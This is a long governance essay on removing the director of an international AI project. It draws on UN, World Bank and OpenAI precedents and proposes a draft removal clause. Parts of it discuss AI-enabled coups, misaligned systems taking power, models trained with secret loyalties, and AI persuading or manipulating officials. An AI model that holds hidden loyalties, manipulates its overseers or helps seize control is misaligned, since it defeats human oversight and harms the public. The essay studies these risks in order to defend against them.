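Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat, was the UN's Secretary-General until 31 December 1996 and wanted a second term. Global Policy Forum, which monitored the UN and plainly sympathized with him, compiled a chronology of how he failed to get one. In April 1996 American officials tried to persuade him to step down, reportedly offering one extra year in return, but he refused. On 13 May the US Secretary of State, Warren Christopher, told him that the United States would veto his reappointment and declined to give a reason.

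In a secret ballot on 19 November 1996, fourteen members of the Security Council supported Boutros-Ghali and only the United States opposed him, but its veto blocked his reappointment. The Council recommended Kofi Annan on 13 December, and the General Assembly appointed him four days later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council in 1996 Recommends Kofi Annan as Secretary-General* (1997).

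It is hard to say why the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros-Ghali. Deseret News' *U.S. vetoes a second term for U.N. secretary general* (1996) reported that the American ambassador, Madeleine Albright, told the Council he had lost the confidence of Congress. American officials also complained that he resisted reform. Boutros-Ghali thought he was vetoed for being too independent. A UN report in May angered Washington by concluding that Israel had deliberately shelled a UN post in Lebanon, but according to the chronology, the United States had decided by early April, so the report cannot have caused the decision. No rule required the United States to settle on one explanation, and no panel tested any of the explanations.

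Nonrenewal is easy to abuse because the head's supporters, not the opponents, have to gather enough votes. If reappointing Moreau took six of nine votes, any four governments could end her tenure without accusing her of anything, while removing her after a panel's finding would take five. Under the weighted votes in Forethought's draft treaty, the United States could block her reappointment on its own.

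It is also a poor replacement for dismissal, because it works on only one date. If trouble begins at a random point in a five-year term, the average wait is two and a half years, and the chance of waiting three months or less is 5 percent.

Even then, the head keeps the job for a while after learning the outcome. Boutros-Ghali had 232 days left in his term after Christopher's visit, and spent much of that time seeking support for a second term. An AI project's director who knew she was leaving would have less reason to please the members and might still control the model weights. Postponing the decision would shorten this period but leave less time to find a successor. A better answer is to decide early and require the board's approval for every major action in the remaining months.

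### Resignation under pressure

In 2007 the World Bank's board could have dismissed the bank's president, Paul Wolfowitz, at will, but it negotiated his resignation instead.

A committee of seven had investigated a promotion and several raises that Wolfowitz arranged for his companion, who worked at the bank. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wolfowitz faulted for ‘damage done’ to the World Bank*, the committee found that he had violated his contract, the code of conduct and numerous staff rules. It asked the board to consider whether he could still lead the bank.

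European governments also had influence as donors. According to a report carried by HuffPost, they had told the Bush administration that Wolfowitz must resign or face a vote of no confidence the following week. If he stayed, some of them planned to cut their contributions and send the money to poor countries by other routes. The threat came when the bank needed about 25 billion dollars from donors to keep up its lending to the poorest countries, up from 18 billion in the previous round (Bretton Woods Project's *Wolfowitz to face trials over Bank fundraising drive* (2007)).

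Wolfowitz announced his resignation on 17 May, three days after the committee's report came out. In a statement, the World Bank's directors accepted that he had acted "ethically and in good faith" and attributed mistakes to "a number of individuals". In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2007), the reporter Tom Gjelten said that Wolfowitz had basically demanded this statement in return for leaving.

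This drawback would be too serious in an AI project. If Moreau had hidden a dangerous flaw in a model and left with a friendly statement, engineers elsewhere might never hear of the flaw, and another laboratory might hire her. The treaty should let the director resign at any time, but it should still require the panel to finish its investigation and publish what it can. The members should not be able to waive that requirement as part of a deal.

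Wolfowitz's resignation took effect on 30 June, 44 days after he announced it. The bank's staff association wanted him put on leave immediately and an acting president appointed, partly because it feared retaliation. He offered to hand over policy, personnel decisions and the running of the board to senior colleagues. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the board adjourned the next day without indicating whether it accepted. An AI treaty could make the handover automatic by ending the director's authority when she gives notice, even if her salary continues.

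Any large contributor can start this kind of campaign in private, and nobody can predict how long it will take. Wolfowitz gave in within weeks, while Trygve Lie held out against the Soviet boycott for two years before announcing his resignation. A contributor can use the same threat against an honest head or a corrupt one. In Wolfowitz's case, a committee had at least examined the facts. In 1996, with no such inquiry, an unnamed American official reportedly warned that Congress would not pay what it owed the UN if Boutros-Ghali stayed.

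In an AI project, a member could threaten to withhold chips or electricity as well as money. The treaty could make contributions due on fixed dates, whoever the director is, and take away a defaulting member's vote on the successor. But this penalty would be hard to impose on a country that hosts half the project's computers. Spreading the computers across more countries would protect the director better than any rule about unpaid dues.

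### Taking away powers

A board can often restrain a head without replacing them. The easiest way is to withdraw powers the board itself delegated.

If the treaty gives the director authority over training runs, the members can take it away only by amending the treaty or removing her. If the treaty instead gives that authority to the governing board, which delegates it to her, the board can take it back by an ordinary vote, within a day if it can meet online. The treaty should therefore give the board the most dangerous powers, such as training large models, deploying them and copying their weights, and let the board delegate them to the director.

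Any board member could propose withdrawing one of Moreau's powers without accusing her of anything. But a hostile majority could avoid both the panel and the removal vote by taking away her powers one by one until she had only an office and a salary. The EU's Court of Justice refused to let Latvia sideline its central bank governor in much the same way.

One way to prevent this is to let the board withdraw powers to take risks but not powers to prevent them. Moreau would always keep the authority to run safety tests, report to every member and pause a system for up to 72 hours. The board could still take over the decision to release a model, so a determined majority would eventually get its way, but it would have to vote openly for the release with her test results in front of it. Withdrawing a power from a suspended director should not lift the freeze on decisions she had blocked.

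**Approval in advance.** The board could also let the director keep a power but require her to get the board's approval before each use. Forethought's draft treaty already requires this for deployment and the release of weights. A board that began to distrust its director could extend the requirement to smaller training runs, new contractors or changes to the monitoring software.

Requiring board approval works before any harm occurs, but it also slows down good directors. If Moreau needed approval for 20 training runs a year and the board took a week over each, the project could spend 140 days waiting. A member could also delay every request until it got something it wanted. A 48-hour deadline would help. If the board missed it, a deployment request should fail, but a request for a routine repair could succeed. The director should never need approval for a pause.

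Under **annual reconfirmation**, the members vote every year on whether the director should continue. The EU's predecessor, the European Coal and Steel Community, had a related rule. According to Del Monte, its 1951 treaty let the assembly censure the executive only when the executive presented its annual report. A later treaty let the assembly censure the executive at any time. This was sensible, because members who discovered a scandal a month after the report would otherwise have had to wait eleven months.

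If Moreau needs five votes out of nine to continue, five governments can end her tenure by abstaining. If she instead continues unless five governments vote against her, they must take a position to remove her. Even the second rule would weaken her independence. Suppose that each year there is a 10 percent chance that the members vote out a sound director for political reasons. Over the four votes in a five-year term, she would have about a one-in-three chance of losing her job (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34).

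An annual vote on the director's delegated powers would be better. These powers would lapse each year unless the board renewed them, so the members would have to decide whether she still needed, for example, the power to start large training runs without their approval. If they refused to renew it, she would remain director but would have to ask before starting such runs.

### Which routes are fast enough

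The next table shows, for five cases, the time from a public or private challenge until the outcome was settled, and any remaining time in office.

| Head | Starting point | Days until the outcome was settled | Further days in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfowitz | Committee's report published | 3 | 44 |
| Bustani | No-confidence motion fails | 32 | 0 |
| Santer | Censure motion fails | About 60 | About 184 |
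| Boutros-Ghali | United States tells him of its veto | 190 | 42 |
| Khan | Allegations become public | 638 | 0 |

The ranking is rough because the counts start at different points. The count for Wolfowitz begins after an investigation, while the count for Karim Khan at the International Criminal Court includes a long one. Khan had also given up his duties after 206 days, when he went on leave. Even his case was faster than the average wait of 913 days for a five-year term to end.

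The OPCW's members could act so quickly against Bustani partly because no independent body examined the charges. An AI project cannot make its removal procedure that fast without giving up independent review, the protection that makes the procedure worth having.

Suppose the members learn on 1 March 2032 that Moreau intends to deploy an unsafe model in three weeks. None of the five heads in the table lost his powers within 21 days. The members' next annual vote on her has about a 6 percent chance of falling within that period, and her term has about a 1 percent chance of ending in it. Two contributors might frighten her into resigning, but they might also cause her to deploy sooner.

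Requiring the board's approval in advance is the fastest safeguard, since Moreau could not lawfully deploy the model until the board agreed. If she already had a general permission, the board could withdraw it on 2 March. A vote of no confidence could take place by 4 March under the European Parliament's minimum timetable, but it would do more damage if the members were wrong about her.

The members also need less evidence to restrict a single power than to remove the director. Suppose that delaying a safe deployment does 1 unit of harm, and allowing a dangerous one does 49. Under the formula for the two errors, they should stop the deployment if the chance that it is dangerous is above 1 in 50. The board need not wait the weeks a panel would take to decide whether Moreau had done anything wrong.

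Both tools work only if the director asks permission or at least obeys a refusal. If Moreau were training a model in secret, the board would have no request to reject, and withdrawing a power she was already exceeding would change little. The members would have to suspend her the same day.

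## Making a dismissal take effect over AI systems

A vote to suspend Moreau, the director from the earlier examples, would end her legal authority. But she might still have her credentials, engineers and guards loyal to her, and AI systems that follow her orders.

Staff loyalty alone can undo a dismissal, as the board of an American AI company learned in 2023.

### OpenAI in November 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had a non-profit board that governed the whole company and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman would leave that post and the board. The directors had concluded that he was "not consistently candid" with them and no longer had confidence in him. They named the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive with immediate effect.

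Murati then pushed to bring Altman back, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On 19 November she was replaced by Emmett Shear, an outsider who had co-founded the company that became Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave evidence of wrongdoing by Altman. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the three directors still holding out resigned and reversed the decision.

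Late on Tuesday the company announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, in a statement quoted in PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). He was formally reinstated on 29 November (Metz, *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, 2023). Of the four directors in office when the company announced his dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

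The dismissal lasted four days in practice. Altman could reverse it without passwords or control of a building because 97 percent of the staff were threatening to leave and had somewhere to go. One of them, the researcher Noam Brown, wrote that without Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023).

The board had also weakened its own position by accusing Altman of a lack of candour without publishing an example, which gave employees little reason to change their minds about him. An independent review came only after his return. Altman and Taylor promised one in their messages to staff (*Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*), and in December the new board chose the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. A panel that published its findings before the vote, as proposed earlier for an AI project, would have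 given the staff evidence to judge, though it might not have persuaded people who feared for the company's future.

If the board dismissed a good chief executive on thin evidence, the staff revolt corrected a mistake. Anything that makes a dismissal harder to undo also protects bad dismissals, which is another reason to establish the facts first.

### What changes when governments are in charge

The employees of an intergovernmental project would find it harder to leave together for a rival. Under Forethought's draft treaty, which the philosopher William MacAskill wrote, member countries would need the project's approval to train models with more than 10^27 calculations, so no company in those countries could offer Moreau's engineers the same work without it. The members would have less to fear from a threat to walk out, but the engineers would also be less able to resist the members' bad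 decisions.

Under the plan, a revolt like OpenAI's could still happen in one way. The project would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, so many engineers would work under a company's chief executive as well as the director. If that executive sided with Moreau, the lawful director could be left without a workforce. The development contract should therefore require the company to follow the lawful director, and let the project move the work elsewhere if the company refuses.

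Governments also have police, courts and control of the electricity supply, which OpenAI's board did not, but they may not be free to use these powers. Agreements between international organizations and their host countries commonly bar local police from the premises unless the head consents. An AI treaty that copied this rule should state that the power to consent passes to the acting director as soon as the director is suspended. Otherwise Moreau could legally keep the police out after her suspension.

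### When a leader no longer needs people

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove an old restraint on leaders. Davidson's long interview about it, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), starts with how people stage coups without AI, because the argument depends on the comparison. It runs roughly as follows:

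1. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power unlawfully needs soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and these people can refuse.
2. AI systems that could do their jobs would make their cooperation unnecessary.
3. A leader would then need only to control the systems. They might openly obey the leader, have a secret loyalty to the leader, or be so capable that exclusive access to them was enough.

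Only 23 OpenAI employees did not sign the letter. AI systems would have had to be doing 97 percent of the company's work for those 23 to keep it running and for the board to ignore everyone else. But if Altman had controlled those systems, he could have ignored the board. Replacing staff with AI therefore favours whoever controls the systems on the day of the vote, which in most organizations is the director.

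One objection is that a leader still depends on things that AI cannot supply, such as chips, electricity and buildings. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes frontier AI as a chain that runs across borders from the model through computing power to applications and deployment, with no organization holding all of it. This dependence offers some protection over a period of months, because a director who defied dismissal would eventually need spare parts, but less over three days, which may be long enough to copy or deploy a model.

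Another objection is that AI systems could be better than staff at refusing unlawful orders, because people obey bad orders out of fear or habit, while developers could train a system to refuse every time. But a director who oversees the training may be able to decide what the system refuses.

The AI might also keep power for itself instead of handing it to the leader. A commenter on the forum version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who relied on AI to take power would make it very easy for misaligned systems (systems with goals their developers did not intend) to take it instead. The leader would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to keep it in check. This risk might deter a careful director, but the members would still need to guard against an attempt, which would be a disaster for them whether the director or the AI ended up in power.

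The strongest objection today is that many companies and governments have advanced AI, so a leader who used one system to defy the law would face other systems. A treaty project might remove that protection. Forethought wants its project to have at least a short-term monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would make control inside the project more important.

### Requiring more than one approval

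The simplest safeguard is a rule that no single person can authorize a training run or a deployment. For the rule to work, the computers must block the job until several people have approved it, and the director must have no power to appoint, promote or dismiss those people. If all the approvers are the director's deputies, the rule may add signatures without limiting the director's control.

Hastings-Woodhouse has the most detailed plan for who should approve, built around the civilian-led board of experts that Congress would create for an American project. Before the project could move a model past a checkpoint, its technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is acceptably safe. The board would then have to agree by a supermajority. The suggested checkpoints are:

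- before the main training run
- after that run, before further training that shapes the model's behaviour
- before anyone uses the model inside the project
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

Simple majorities would be enough for minor, reversible decisions. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors on the site. One precedent is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can be from one party. That board can only make recommendations on nuclear safety, but Hastings-Woodhouse wants the proposed board to have binding powers closer to those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants.

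The plan would suit an international project well, with governments rather than a president nominating the experts. Another strength is that the board would judge only technical safety and leave strategy to others, so a dispute over a director's politics would not have to become a dispute over a model. The main weakness is that human review may be too slow. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that if AI researchers made the project 30 times faster, it might need 30 times as many hours of human review, and recommends a hard limit on the acceleration. Without one, experts could approve work they had not had time to understand.

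### Splitting the weights

MacAskill attaches the condition "if technically feasible" to his proposal that decrypting the weights should take six of the nine founders.

The mathematics, at least, is old. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method in 1979 for splitting a secret number, such as the key to an encrypted file. To split a key S among nine founders so that any six can recover it, the project would choose five random numbers and form the polynomial

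f(x) = S + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Founder 1 would receive f(1), founder 2 would receive f(2), and so on. Any six values determine the polynomial, and therefore S. With five values, every possible key remains equally likely, provided the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. Representatives of several founders would have to supervise the creation of the key, because anyone who created it unsupervised would know it.

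After a dismissal, neither Moreau nor her successor could open a stored model without key parts from six governments. But under the voting rule proposed earlier, five of the nine members can remove a director. If the vote were five to four, the four on the losing side could withhold their parts of the key, and nobody could open the models. The treaty should oblige founders to cooperate with the lawful director. If they refused anyway, the models would at least stay locked.

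The bigger limitation is that a model has to be decrypted before anyone can use it, so splitting the key protects models in storage but gives no control over one that is already running. It would do little about a director who misused a system during her normal work.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers the opposite approach, in which a joint project with strong security gives a full copy of the weights to a licensed company or agency in each participating country. Fewer people would then depend on the director, but a government that supported Moreau would already have everything she needed to carry on.

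Neither approach protects countries outside the group. *The coup that arrived early* makes this point about Glasswing, an arrangement in which a small coalition of organizations controls access to powerful AI capabilities. Even if a coalition's members watch one another closely, they still have exclusive access. Nine governments could stop Moreau from taking over the project and then misuse it together.

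### Shutdown controls

Forethought's proposal does not specify whether one founder's leader could use the data centres' kill switches alone. If one founder is enough, any founding government can stop the project during a trade dispute, but if six are needed, a real emergency may be over before they agree.

Suppose that in an emergency each founder has a 70 percent chance of agreeing to a shutdown within the hour. Suppose too that in any year each has a 5 percent chance of wanting one for selfish reasons. If the founders decide independently, the results are:

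| Founders needed for a shutdown | Chance that enough agree in an emergency | Chance in a year that enough want to abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | 37% |
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 7% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 73% | Almost zero |

Three looks like a good number, though the percentages are invented. Close allies would not decide independently, so the treaty might require the three to include countries from different regions. Restarting the computers should take a vote of the full board.

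Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a data centre that is safe from foreign hackers should have no connection to outside networks, so nobody could switch it off remotely. In the American plan, the president would order a designated official inside the project to switch it off. Officials would take turns in this role and have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. An international project could station officials from several founding members at each site. Their safety would depend partly on the host country, so the largest host would remain the hardest member to stop.

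Some governments may reject remote off-switches altogether. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a warning by Heim, a specialist in the governance of computing power, that such a switch could deter even allied countries from using the chips that contain it. The paper also argues that no single government, vendor or regulator should have sole authority over such controls. Sharing the controls among the founders answers that argument, but countries that only buy the project's services would still depend on switches that others control.

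### Moving the director's credentials

When the members suspend Moreau, her access should end without anyone having to ask her to give it up. The computers should therefore attach each power to the office of director and keep a separate record of who holds the office. Changing one entry in that record would end Moreau's access and give access to the acting director the members had approved in advance.

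The procedure proposed earlier would require the inspector and three board members to sign an emergency suspension, and the computers could require the same four signatures before locking the director out. The security team that maintains the record should report to the inspector, because if it reported to the director, she would be in charge of the people who had to lock her out.

Credentials that expire would provide a second safeguard. If Moreau's access lasted 12 hours at a time and only the security team could renew it, she would lose any permission overlooked at her dismissal within half a day. A fault in the renewal system could lock everybody out, so monitoring and the power to pause should not depend on it.

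The transfer also has to deal with orders Moreau has already given. Suppose the suspension takes effect at noon, while a training run she approved at nine is still under way and dozens of AI agents are working on tasks she set. Blocking new orders would leave all of this running. Any work that only she had authorized, apart from security and monitoring, should pause until the acting director and the inspector have reviewed it.

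An automatic transfer is dangerous if the suspension is fraudulent, because it would give the plotters control of the project in seconds. The freeze on decisions Moreau had blocked should therefore extend to all new deployments and all copying of weights until the full board confirms the suspension. The acting director could still pause, maintain and repair systems. If the accusation were true, the freeze would set the members back a week and do very little other harm.

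### Systems that answer to the office

Developers could also train the AI systems to follow the lawful director and stop obeying a suspended one. The limits on personal and national loyalty in Forethought's draft treaty are a partial solution, but a system without such loyalties must still be able to identify who has the authority to instruct it.

The AI system should determine who is director by checking the same signed record as the other computers, not by interpreting the treaty. If it interpreted the treaty itself and two people claimed to be director, it would be choosing the head of an international organization, and whoever had trained it would have influenced the choice. If the record is missing or contradictory, the system should continue safety work and refuse to do anything irreversible.

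This safeguard fails if the training does not work or if someone has tampered with it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, use the term "secret loyalties" for hidden training that makes a model pursue one party's interests across many situations. They recommend several defences: securing the computers, auditing the training data, examining the finished model's behaviour and internal workings, and monitoring it in use. Monitoring matters most here because it does not depend on the other checks having succeeded. Banerjee and Aarne consider all of these approaches significantly underdeveloped and doubt that market incentives will produce the necessary work.

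An AI project should train its systems to obey whoever currently holds the office of director, but should not rely on that training to enforce a dismissal. Cutting off a dismissed director's access works even if the systems would still obey her.

### Logs outside the director's control

Records that Moreau cannot alter would help the panel judge the original accusation. After the vote, they would also show whether she had given any orders since her suspension and who had carried them out. With them, an engineer who received conflicting instructions could prove which ones he had followed, and might be braver about refusing hers.

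The project would need copies of the logs in at least two countries and a team with the time and skill to read them. A large project would produce far more records than people could check, so the inspector would need AI tools from a different supplier. The copies would also contain the project's secrets, so each one would be another target for spies. Even perfect logs would not prevent an unlawful deployment, since an inspector who read about it the next morning would learn of it only after the model had been in use overnight.

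### Keeping the project's AI out of the vote

A director who cannot defy a dismissal vote may try to persuade delegations to vote against removal. Moreau would have access to AI systems that could write to every delegation, answer each objection immediately and continue without a break until the vote. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this could work.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted about a non-political topic instead.

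| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on full pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

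These participants were paid volunteers in an online study. An ambassador voting on Moreau's future would have instructions from a government and know the case well, and AI's advantage was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the topic. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, but that helps little when the ballot closes after three days. With nine members and five votes needed, changing one government's mind can decide the result.

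The experiments also suggest a remedy, which is to limit the length and speed of AI replies. AI won mainly because it wrote more. It wrote about 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

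The treaty should therefore give Moreau and her accusers the same page limit and the same speaking time, and have the panel check factual claims before the members vote. Private messages about the case should go into a file that every member can read. These rules would restrain people whether or not they used AI, so nobody would have to prove which sentences a machine had written.

There should also be a ban on using the project's systems. From the day of the complaint until the vote, neither the director nor any member could use an unreleased model to write to voters, predict their positions or advise them on the case. Both sides could still use AI sold to the public, since Moreau should have the same tools as everyone else to prepare her defence. The inspector could use the logs to enforce the ban, but only on the project's own computers. A government with a stronger private system would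 keep its advantage, which is why the page limit matters.

Warnings may also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a general warning before conversations with a persuasive AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a stronger version on 60 British policy issues. Some participants saw a card stating the chatbot's persuasive purpose and its exact instructions, which reduced persuasion on every issue by an estimated 2 points or more. A simple label had only a small effect. A delegation that uses a chatbot to study the case should be able to see the chatbot's instructions.

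### What exists in 2026

AI companies, like most large firms, routinely use passwords, access controls and activity logs. Any employer can cancel a departing manager's access. AI companies' safety frameworks also set thresholds at which they would restrict or pause a model, although Hastings-Woodhouse found many of these poorly defined in 2025. Outsiders still struggle to learn who could actually stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that laboratories publish a map of their governance and a register of decisions, and discusses what the first laboratory to do so would achieve.

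The safeguards that would matter most against a defiant director are still proposals. They include splitting the weights among governments, sharing shutdown controls between countries, transferring credentials on a treaty body's order, and training systems to recognize a lawful office. The ban on using a project's AI to influence a removal vote is also a proposal, though the experiments give it a better factual basis than most.

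Some of the hardware would take time to build. Hastings-Woodhouse describes chips that would block operations outside agreed rules, and cites an estimate that convincing prototypes would take about 18 months of concerted research. If Moreau is to take office on 1 January 2030, that research would have to begin by July 2028 just to have prototypes ready by then. The project would still have to test the chips and install them in every data centre.

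## A draft clause and how it performs in six cases

The article below is for an AI project with twelve member states, each with one vote and one seat on the governing board. It relies on two bodies proposed earlier, the independent inspector and the panel of two judges and a technical expert.

### The article

> **1. Grounds.** The members may remove the director only on a ground listed in the annex. An honest judgment about risk is never a ground, and neither is refusing an unlawful order. However, the director must obey any feasible pause order signed by four members, and may challenge it only afterwards.

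The annex would list the seven grounds proposed earlier, from unauthorized training to lasting incapacity. Like the International Criminal Court's rules, it defines misconduct in detail, so the members could not remove a director for mediocre performance. Requiring four signatures for a pause is a compromise between acting quickly and preventing abuse. Under the invented percentages used earlier for shutdown controls, at least four of the twelve members would agree to a pause in 99.8 percent of emergencies, and the chance of four wanting one for selfish reasons in any year would be about 0.2 percent.

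> **2. Complaints.** Any member, employee, contractor or auditor may report the director to the inspector, who may also open a case without a report. Within ten days, the inspector must reject any complaint that would not be a ground for removal even if true.

In the case against Karim Khan, the court's Prosecutor, the internal investigators waited for a formal complaint. This paragraph of the clause carries the opposite risk, that the inspector will receive many bad complaints.

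> **3. Investigation.** The inspector gathers the evidence and gives it to a panel. If the inspector has a conflict of interest, an outside investigator from an approved list takes over. The panel must decide whether it is more likely than not that a ground exists. It has 60 days from the suspension or, if there is none, from the day the inspector accepts the complaint. If it misses the deadline, a second panel has 30 days to decide.

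Outside investigators come from the Khan case too, but here the panel questions the witnesses itself.

> **4. Suspension.** The inspector and four members may suspend the director immediately, on full pay, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a ground for removal exists. The suspension ends after seven days unless the board confirms it, with more votes for than against and at least five in favour. A confirmed suspension ends 90 days after it began, and the panel may extend it once, by 30 days. The inspector may end it at any time. The members may not suspend the director again on the same facts.

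Suspension in two steps follows the constitution of the International Refugee Organization, which Papers Past reproduces, but adds the deadline that the constitution lacked.

A simpler rule would let four members suspend the director for 30 days and require seven votes to extend the suspension. The board would then not have to vote in the confused first week, but a false accusation could keep the director out four times as long.

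> **5. Acting director.** Each year the board approves an ordered list of three possible acting directors. The first person on the list who is not under investigation takes over during any suspension, absence, incapacity or vacancy. During a suspension, nobody may take a step that the director had refused to approve, unless the panel finds that waiting would be dangerous. Until the board confirms the suspension, nobody may deploy a new model or copy its weights. After a removal, the board must choose a successor within 120 days, and the acting director may not be a candidate.

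Intelsat's treaty also provided for an acting head during a vacancy, absence or incapacity. But the text that JAXA reproduces let the board choose the officer when the need arose, so a hostile board could have picked somebody obedient. Approving the list in advance makes that harder. The clause sets a deadline for choosing a successor because elections can be slow. Khan's election took nearly 18 months, according to *The ICC looks ahead after the ouster of its chief prosecutor* (Quell, 2026).

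> **6. Hearing.** The director may see the evidence, call witnesses and answer the accusation before the panel, and may address the members before they vote, by video if necessary. The complainant may also give evidence and make a written submission. The director takes no other part in the decision.

This follows Article 46 of the Rome Statute, which guarantees an accused official "full opportunity to present and receive evidence" but otherwise excludes the official from the decision. The wording comes from the University of Minnesota's *Composition and Administration of the Court*. The complainant's submission follows the Khan case, in which, according to FIDH, both sides reportedly wrote to the Bureau. The director's address to the members would add a day, but every government would hear it before voting.

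> **7. Vote.** If the panel finds that a ground exists, the board votes by secret ballot within 14 days. The ballot stays open for three days. Removal requires the votes of seven of the twelve members. If the panel finds that a member took part in the misconduct, that member has no vote and does not count towards the total. A vote without a finding has no effect.

This rule requires an absolute majority, like the court's rule for its Prosecutor. The earlier model of nine independent judgments gives similar results for twelve. After a finding against the director, it puts the chance that the director is dangerous at 50 percent if six of the twelve vote for removal, 84 percent if seven do, and 97 percent if eight do. If removal took eight votes, five governments could keep a director who was very probably dangerous.

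> **8. Reasons.** The panel publishes its findings and reasons before the vote. It may withhold the names of complainants and witnesses, and any detail that would help someone misuse the project's systems. The board's decision must state the ground.

The Administrative Tribunal called the reasons for dismissing José Bustani from the OPCW "extremely vague". The International Criminal Court's members gave more specific reasons for removing Karim Khan. But according to Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026), the Assembly's president stressed that complaints, investigations and disciplinary proceedings were confidential. Confidentiality is reasonable in a harassment case, but keeping a dangerous flaw in a model confidential could put its users at risk. The draft clause therefore lets people's names be kept confidential, but not the director's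 actions.

> **9. Review.** Within 90 days of removal, the former director may appeal to the tribunal named in the treaty. The tribunal may award money or order a new hearing before a different panel. It may not delay the removal or return the former director to office.

The choice of tribunal affects what a director could win. UN Today explains that the International Labour Organization's tribunal normally cancels an unlawful decision, and awards money instead where cancelling it is "not possible or advisable". A project would have to get this tribunal to agree to the narrower remedies, or create its own appeal body.

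The UN's tribunals normally limit compensation to two years' net base salary. In its *Judgment No. UNDT/2022/025* (2022), the UN Dispute Tribunal listed factors that affect the amount, including the level of the post, the time left on the contract and the chances of renewal. If Moreau, the director from the earlier examples, lost her job on 1 March 2032, she would have 34 months left in her term. On a salary of 400,000 euros, the limit would reduce her compensation from about 1.13 million euros to 800,000. An AI project should pay her for the whole remaining term, since the project would not reinstate her.

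There is also a precedent for a new hearing. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2017-UNAT-725* (2017) describes a lower tribunal's order that sent a staff member's claim back for reconsideration and awarded a month's salary for the delay. The Secretary-General appealed the order. If a second panel cleared Moreau, her successor would stay, but she could apply for the post again when it fell vacant.

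> **10. Systems.** The director's authority and access pass to the acting director as soon as the inspector records a suspension or removal. Except for security and monitoring, work that only the director had authorized stops until the acting director and the inspector have reviewed it. A dispute about pay or the contract does not delay the transfer.

None of the eleven founding treaties compared earlier deals with access to computers. The closest precedent is the IMF's rule that its head leaves office when the board so decides. The freeze in paragraph 5 limits the damage from a fraudulent suspension. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. The inspector's record should likewise be kept on software that the project did not build.

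### Changing the numbers

| Decision | Twelve equal members | One member with 52% | Two powers that must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend immediately | Inspector and 4 members, for 7 days | The same | Inspector and either power, for 30 days |
| Continue the suspension | 5 members, with more for than against | The same | The panel, or both powers |
| Remove after a finding | 7 members | 7 members, or Intelsat's rule as a fallback | Either power |
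| Amend the article | 8 members | 8 members | Both powers |

#### One member holds 52 percent

If votes are weighted by financial contribution, the largest contributor alone decides whether to remove the director. The simplest solution is to give each member one vote in every decision under the article.

If the largest member refuses, the drafters could fall back on Intelsat's voting rule, which capped each governor's vote at 40 percent and required either two-thirds of the weighted vote or the support of all but three governors. Under JAXA's *Article IX*, the other governors shared any excess over the cap equally. If the eleven smaller members of an AI project held equal shares, the largest would need five of them to remove the director. Nine of the eleven could remove her against the largest member's wishes, though that would be difficult.

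Three other parts of Forethought's plan would also have to change:

- **Seats.** Only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment sit on the board. The eight smaller founders share 15 percent, so New Zealand could easily fall below the line and lose the power to sign a suspension. Every founder should have a seat.
- **The inspector's budget.** Ordinary decisions take a simple majority of the weighted vote, so the largest member could cut the budget by itself. The treaty should fix the budget for several years at a time.
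- **Amendments.** Two-thirds of the weighted vote can amend the draft treaty. The largest member could reach that alone if companies bought most of the equity on sale, and then repeal the removal article.

No amendment should apply to a director who is already under investigation. According to Quell, Khan's lawyers complained that the rules in his case had changed to his disadvantage.

#### Two powers must agree

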